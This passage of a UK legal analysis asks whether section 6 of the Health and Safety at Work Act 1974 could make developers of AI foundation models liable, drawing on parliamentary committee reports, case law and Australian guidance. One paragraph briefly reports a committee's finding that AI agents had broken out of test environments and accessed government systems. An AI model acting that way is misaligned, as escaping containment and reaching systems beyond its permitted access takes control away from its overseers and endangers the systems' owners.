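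The committee's remedy is an AI Bill, which it outlined in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary issued the same day. The Bill would require everyone who designs, develops or deploys AI to carry out due diligence, meaning the checks necessary to prevent an unacceptable risk to human rights. The extent of these checks would depend on each party's role in the supply chain and the gravity of the risk. Systems with a high risk of causing human rights harms would need advance approval, and a single new regulator would set codes of practice and punish breaches.

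Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, adds that the committee saw the EU's AI Act as a useful starting point for working out the due diligence duties. The committee would also ban some things outright, including software that infers people's emotions and very powerful AI that risks serious and widespread harm, for example by evading human control. For the rest, it preferred broad principles in the statute and detail in codes of practice, which regulators can update faster. The 1974 Act is structured similarly, with approved codes beneath its general duties.

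Context is still a problem under this scheme. Rijo gives shopping and planning social events as the committee's examples of low-risk uses, but a model that plans parties can also summarise notes at a chemical plant. If the law treats the model as high-risk because of what somebody might do with it, precautions that only the plant needs will also apply to party planning. Classifying each product by its use would return much of the work to the integrator and the employer. Grading the duties by role helps, but the developer would still have to know which uses to prepare for.

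The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee followed on 18 November with *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which is about frontier AI, the most capable models. The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's framework, several of which concern the period before a customer has the product. It found that the government has no statutory power to get access to a model, that developers need not have their safety claims independently verified or produce evidence of safety before release, and that controls on training and on developers' internal use of their models are insufficient. The committee also wanted mandatory incident reporting and a power to halt deployment. It noted that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, had recently broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. An employer's risk assessment does not protect against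 harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it.

The committee thought that five approaches might be needed together: a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm, targeted rules for known risks, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety. A duty to prevent harm is appealing for the same reason as section 6, which is that the company that knows the product best has to work out how to make it safe. Parliament would also have to settle questions it settled long ago for machinery, such as how much effort is enough, what happens when a customer alters the product, and who has to prove what. Without a limit like "reasonably practicable", the developer of a general-purpose model could hardly ever comply, because some customer will always find a way to cause harm with it.

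New duties would also be hard to enforce. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are difficult to control once released. Ritchie replies that Britain can still keep an unacceptable model out of its market, and that a regulator able to do so would strengthen the country's position in negotiations. This argument is more convincing for products that British firms buy from a known supplier than for open-weight models that have already spread online.

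### Where the legislation stands

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. Rijo found that no AI Bill had appeared by 3 October 2026. By then Andy Burnham had become prime minister, and Narayan had gained a broader role and the right to attend cabinet.

On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which commits it to very little. Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and what risks they should address.

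The government's reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights was due by 14 November. On 17 November, a number of organisations and experts complained to the prime minister that it had not appeared. The Open Rights Group published their letter, *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), online on 1 December. Until Parliament passes a new law, workers put at risk by AI products can rely only on existing law.

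### How each position compares with the section 6 proposal

HSE and ministers share most of Carnegie UK's premises. They agree that existing law covers AI, that it should set goals and leave the methods open, that HSE should enforce it at work, and that an employer keeps its duties when it buys a product from someone else. They differ from Carnegie UK in what they ask of suppliers. Ministers rely on developers to submit models for testing voluntarily, whereas section 6, if it applies, makes testing a legal duty. HSE could move a long way towards Carnegie UK's position without new legislation by setting out in its guidance what it expects an AI supplier to test and to tell its customers. It would first have to be confident that section 6 covers software.

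The Joint Committee on Human Rights agrees with Carnegie UK that each firm in the chain should have duties that match its role. Section 6 would also limit the use of contracts to shift responsibility, which the committee objects to. Firms can agree by contract who pays damages, but they cannot transfer a criminal duty, apart from the narrow relief that a written undertaking gives. However, section 6 would do little about most of the harms in the committee's report, because it protects health and safety at work, while the committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, both in and outside work. The committee also wanted prior approval for high-risk systems and better redress. Section 6 does not require prior approval, and a breach of it gives the injured person no right to sue.

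The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee comes closest to Carnegie UK in wanting a general duty on developers to prevent harm. It differs from the section 6 proposal in wanting safety evidence before release, independent verification and mandatory reporting. Section 6 lets a supplier choose its own tests, and does not require it to show the results to a regulator before selling the product or to report incidents to HSE. The two differ less on the power to halt deployment of AI at work, because HSE's inspectors can already issue prohibition notices. But a notice that stops one warehouse from using a model would leave the model on sale to all the others.

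## Whether section 6 can reach a foundation model

To prosecute a developer under section 6, HSE would first have to prove that the developer's model is an article for use at work. A search found no judgment on whether software alone can be such an article. The answer therefore depends on the wording of the 1974 Act and on cases about other laws.

### Software as plant or a component

Software inside a machine is the easier case. In September 2007 a maintenance technician at a glass factory in Bishop Auckland was looking for a fault in a cutting line, with his arm beneath a suspended sheet of glass weighing almost a ton. He had activated the emergency stop, but when a colleague moved past a sensor, the line released the sheet and it severed his hand. HSE found that the control program allowed the release even during an emergency stop, and that a failure to integrate a new tilt table with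 the older equipment had made the problem worse. RHSS Ltd's *Equipment supplier fined after County Durham worker's hand severed* (2012) reports that a jury convicted Lisec (UK and Ireland) Ltd, which had made and installed the table, after a month-long trial. The court fined the firm £100,000 and ordered it to pay £150,000 in costs.

The charge was under section 6(3), the duty on installers, and concerned physical machinery. The conviction shows that faulty code can contribute to a breach of section 6, but it does not settle whether code is itself an article. A control program that a separate firm writes for such a line could well count as a component. A foundation model that summarises shift notes is not part of any machine except the computer it runs on, which the developer usually controls when customers use the model online.

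HSE would probably have to argue that such a model is "equipment". The statutory definition helps a little, because it says what plant "includes" and so may not be a complete list. Judges have also read a similar term broadly. In *Spencer-Franks v Kellogg Brown and Root Ltd and others* (2008), the House of Lords had to decide whether a door-closing mechanism that injured a technician trying to repair it on an oil rig was "work equipment" under separate regulations. According to the New Law Journal, the test was whether the thing performs a useful, practical function in relation to the purposes of the business. A model that summarises a chemical plant's handover notes would easily pass that test.

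But a door closer is a physical object, and so is everything else that section 6 seems to describe. Its wording refers to articles that people construct, clean, install and dismantle. Courts are also wary of stretching a criminal offence. In *Vibixa Ltd v Komori UK Ltd & Ors* (2006), a case about fires in printing presses, the Court of Appeal said that imposing criminal liability in a "non-transparent way" would probably violate article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires offences to be clear in advance. The court was discussing how ministers cite their powers when making regulations, and it did not need to decide the point, but a developer's lawyers could use the same reasoning.

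Cases on whether software counts as "goods" reach different conclusions, and they offer only an analogy because they concern other statutes. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a dispute over faulty software for administering a local tax, one of the appeal judges said, in a remark not necessary to the decision, that a disk carrying a program was goods but the program itself was not. The law firm Kemp Little wrote in *Court holds regularly licensing software is 'sale of goods'* that a similar view prevailed until 2016, under which software was not goods unless it came bundled with hardware.

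The later dispute began when Computer Associates ended its agreement with The Software Incubator, a company that promoted its software. The Software Incubator claimed compensation as a commercial agent, which it could get only if it had been negotiating the sale of goods. The High Court awarded it £475,000 in 2016, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2018, holding that software delivered electronically was not goods. The UK Supreme Court then referred the question to the Court of Justice of the EU, which held in *Software Incubator v Computer Associates* (2021) that software can be goods however it reaches the customer, because goods are products that have a money value and can be the subject of commercial transactions.

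That reasoning does not carry over easily to section 6. The judgment interpreted an EU directive on commercial agents. Its definition of goods concerns what people trade, while "plant" concerns what they use at work, so a crate of apples is goods but not plant. A higher court's ruling on section 6 would settle the matter, as would an amendment adding software to the Act's definition of plant. A guilty plea would not, because nobody would have argued the point. HSE's planned guidance could explain how the regulator reads the Act but could not bind a court.

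### A model designed for no particular job

Even if software can be plant, section 6 covers it only if the developer designed it for use at work, though work need not be its only intended use. A developer could argue that it designed the model for no particular use and that its customers chose the purpose.

A maker of standard bolts is in a similar position. It does not know whether a given bolt will end up in a baler or a garden gate, but if it sells to machine builders, it can hardly deny that it designed the bolts as components. A developer that sells business subscriptions, tests its model on office tasks and publishes instructions for integrators would find that just as hard to deny about its model. A university group that releases a model as an experiment would have a better argument. The best evidence would be the developer's own plans, test results and advertising, so the answer could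 differ from one model to the next.

### Online access as supply

A developer supplies its model only if it sells, leases or hires it out. Otherwise it still has a designer's duties to test and to research risks, but it owes nobody information. An employer that relies on an online model could then have no right to be told about a known fault.

A paid download is the closest thing to a sale. The Court of Justice of the EU treated the download and the licence as a single transaction, and held that a permanent licence granted for a fee transfers ownership of the downloaded copy. A fixed-period licence looks more like hire. A free download of an open-weight model is probably neither a sale nor a hire, because nobody pays for it.

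With online access, the customer sends a request to the developer's computers and gets back an answer. HSE could call this hire, because the customer pays to use something that still belongs to the developer, as a shop does with a hired baler. The developer would reply that the shop has the baler on its premises, whereas the customer never has a copy of the model. The customer is probably buying a service, like someone who pays a courier to deliver a parcel without hiring the van.

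In that case HSE might rely on section 3, which does not require an article or a supply. But section 3 has no equivalent of section 6's specific duties on product testing and research. Parliament could remove the doubt by adding paid online access to the definition of supply.

### What a developer must foresee

The 1974 Act excludes only unforeseeable dangers. A baler has few likely misuses, but customers choose how to use a general-purpose model, often after the developer has finished testing it.

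Developers can fairly object that if every imaginable use is foreseeable, the limit means nothing. A narrower reading would require them to foresee the kind of task and the kind of error, but not the particular accident, such as a fitter at one chemical plant leaving a pipe open. A developer that advertises its model for summarising documents can foresee that some customers will give it safety documents, and that leaving out a warning could get somebody hurt.

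An online developer may also have better evidence of how customers use its product than a machine maker has, because their requests pass through its computers. Suppose its records show that 400 of its 20,000 business customers use the model to write maintenance instructions. The developer would struggle to argue that an error in those instructions was unforeseeable, even if its terms forbid that use. A court would probably give the ban less weight if the developer knew customers were ignoring it.

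A developer that foresees a use does not have to make the model perfectly safe for it. If the developer cannot reasonably reduce the errors any further, clear information about when they happen becomes more important.

### Control after fine-tuning or download

Section 6 duties extend only to matters within a firm's control, but the section does not define control. A developer that runs its model online can correct it, block some requests or withdraw it. Once a customer has downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, the developer can do none of this to the customer's copy. But the developer did control the original training, the tests and the decision to release the weights, so it is hard to blame the customer for a fault already present at release.

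Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, makes it harder to say who is at fault when the model makes a mistake. One way to find out is to run the same tests on the original and fine-tuned versions. Suppose the original model misses a hazard in one of every 1,000 safety documents, and a customer's fine-tuned version misses one in 50. The developer would say that this twentyfold increase was outside its control. HSE could reply that the developer had sold the fine-tuning service, knew that fine-tuning could damage the model in this way and gave no warning. The argument resembles the one about a baler gate that is too easy to remove. The customer may also have become a designer, with section 6 duties of its own.

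A model does not necessarily stop being an article when its developer loses control of it. In *Spencer-Franks v Kellogg Brown and Root Ltd and others*, the House of Lords recognised that it was difficult to hold an employer strictly liable for equipment it did not control. It addressed that difficulty through the rule limiting the employer's responsibility, and refused to give "equipment" an "artificial" meaning. A court that took the same approach to section 6 would ask what the developer could still have done.

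### Foreign developers and importers

The best evidence that section 6 can apply to a foreign company is the piling rig case, *R v Bristol Magistrates' Court, ex parte Junttan Oy* (2003), in which the House of Lords let HSE prosecute a Finnish manufacturer although the machinery regulations also covered its rig. The rig's hammer killed Andrew Bourner at a sewage plant in Avonmouth, in an accident that Casemine's *Concurrent Prosecution Framework* dates to 9 February 1999. HSE served an improvement notice and Junttan modified its rigs, but HSE then charged the company.

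The district judge was willing to hear the charge, but the Divisional Court sided with Junttan. The Law Gazette reported that the majority in the House of Lords held that EU law let a country enforce the same machinery requirements through more than one of its own laws.

The decision shows that a foreign manufacturer that supplies a British customer can face a charge under section 6. The appeal was about which law HSE could use, so the Lords did not have to decide whether Junttan was guilty, who counts as an importer, or whether a firm can commit the offence if its product never physically enters Britain. The last question matters for an online model, which may never leave a data centre in another country, whereas the rig was in Avonmouth when it killed somebody.

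When a British firm uses such a model, the importer could be the integrator that builds the model into a British product, the developer's British subsidiary if it sells access, or an employer that subscribes directly to the foreign service. Section 6 covers anyone who imports an article in the course of business, whether or not they mean to resell it.

That last result would be harsh, because an importer cannot escape responsibility by saying that a foreign company controlled the design. A café with a chatbot subscription could become answerable for how an American company trained its model. The café would still have some protection, since it would only have to do what is reasonably practicable and could rely on other people's tests where reasonable. An integrator that sells to hundreds of warehouses could reasonably be expected to do much more.

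There may also be no importer of the model. Importing usually means bringing something into the country, and customs officers' power to detain imported articles makes little sense if nothing is at the border. The case for importation is stronger for downloaded weights, because a copy arrives in Britain. Parliament could settle the question by treating the first British business in the value chain as the importer, or by requiring foreign developers to appoint a British representative. Without such a representative, it would be hard to collect a fine from a developer that has no assets in Britain.

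### Which harms count

Physical injury is the clearest case, and the injured person may not have to be the worker. Section 6(1)(a) requires an article to be safe while a person at work is using it, without specifying whose safety is meant. If an AI tool sends a forklift into a visiting customer, the customer's injury seems to be covered.

The 1974 Act covers work-related ill health in principle. It counts impairment of a person's mental condition as a personal injury, so a rota program that leaves staff exhausted, or monitoring software that makes them ill with stress, could create a risk to health. It is difficult to prove that the software caused the harm, because a manager approves the rota and the real problem may be too few staff. Sickness records from before and after the employer introduced the software, or from similar sites without it, would help to separate the causes.

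Discrimination and loss of privacy are not health risks in themselves. A recruitment model that marks down women may break equality law without breaching section 6, and software that reads employees' private messages may break data protection law. If constant surveillance makes a worker ill, section 6 might cover the illness but not the loss of privacy.

Section 6 is also not aimed at damage to property. In the printing press case, fires had destroyed three presses without putting anyone's health at risk. The Court of Appeal held that a buyer could not rely on health and safety regulations made under the 1974 Act to claim for damaged property or the resulting loss of profit. Harm unconnected with work, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager at home to self-harm, falls outside section 6 because nobody is using the product at work.

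### The prosecution record

Inspectors used section 6 sparingly from the start. Hansard's *Health and Safety at Work* lists the charges that the factory inspectorate brought against employers, a category that included all companies, between 1975 and 1983. They total 134 under section 6 and 2,234 under section 2, or about one section 6 charge for every 17 under section 2. The inspectorate brought 111 of the section 6 charges from 1977 to 1980 and only nine from 1981 to 1983. Weak cases do not seem to explain the low total, because 83% of the section 6 charges ended in conviction, compared with 88% under section 2.

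These figures count charges, and one prosecution can include several. Hansard (1979) gives 74 prosecutions and 91 charges under section 6 across all of HSE's inspectorates up to December 1979. A search found no later total, though HSE's online register of convictions could provide one.

Fines vary widely between cases. DIG Corrugated Machinery supplied a machine with inadequate guards, and a worker lost the fingers and thumb of his left hand. The company pleaded guilty under section 6(1)(a) and was fined £6,500, according to SHP, a health and safety magazine. The court also fined two other companies, Postpack and Damasco UK, under the regulations on the use of work equipment, so it dealt with both sides of the supply chain after one accident.

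SHP's *Supplier of defective machine fined over farmer fatality* reports that McHale Engineering pleaded guilty under section 6(1) after a bale-wrapping machine it supplied killed a farmer. The machine did not stop safely when its trip bar was activated. The court fined McHale £45,000 plus £70,000 in costs. McHale told the court that it had spent around £500,000 correcting the design. It had also written to all users and suppliers of the machine, offering a kit to improve the brakes. An AI developer could correct an online model for every customer at once, but could only ask those who had downloaded the weights to replace them.

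The search found no section 6 prosecution over an AI product. The closest was the case against Lisec, which involved a fault in ordinary control software. This does not show that section 6 cannot apply to AI, because inspectors may have charged the employer instead or not known that AI was involved. But it leaves developers and HSE with no AI conviction to learn from or cite.

### Australia's reading of similar duties

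Australia has gone further in saying that such duties cover software. Safe Work Australia, the national body responsible for the model work health and safety laws, says that designers of AI and digital technologies must ensure, so far as reasonably practicable, that their products are designed without risks to health and safety. Its guidance includes software, machine learning and generative AI among these technologies. Thomsons' *AI at work* dates the guidance's release to 23 July 2026.

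Under the guidance, designers should decide a product's intended use and limitations, identify hazards, control the risks, and give businesses adequate information about them. This is close to what section 6 would require of a developer. However, the guidance mentions only designers, not manufacturers, importers or suppliers, so it doesn't help determine who imports a foreign model or whether online access is supply.

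The guidance also has limited legal weight. Safe Work Australia is not a regulator, and the Victorian Trades Hall Council's *New Safe Work Australia guidance* points out that the document does not bind workplaces under Victoria's own safety law. The council, a union body, adds that the guidance lists excessive surveillance and discriminatory decisions among the possible hazards. Section 6 would not easily support such a broad list, although the Australian duty is also to control risks to health and safety.

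The Australian guidance leaves most of the work to businesses that use AI. FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* reports that these businesses have to manage the risks of changes to their systems, including updates that software providers "push" to them. It is still unclear how far they can rely on a provider's expertise. *Is AI raising the bar on your WHS obligations*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says that Safe Work Australia has identified a need for clearer definitions of roles and responsibilities.

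Mondaq's *Use of AI and automation in the workplace to be regulated* describes a New South Wales bill that proposed a duty on businesses to ensure that "digital work systems" do not create health and safety risks to workers. The bill defined the term to include algorithms, AI, online platforms and software. The duty falls on the business that uses the system, so a developer would not owe it merely for having trained the model. But with a definition like that, a court would not have to decide whether software is plant.
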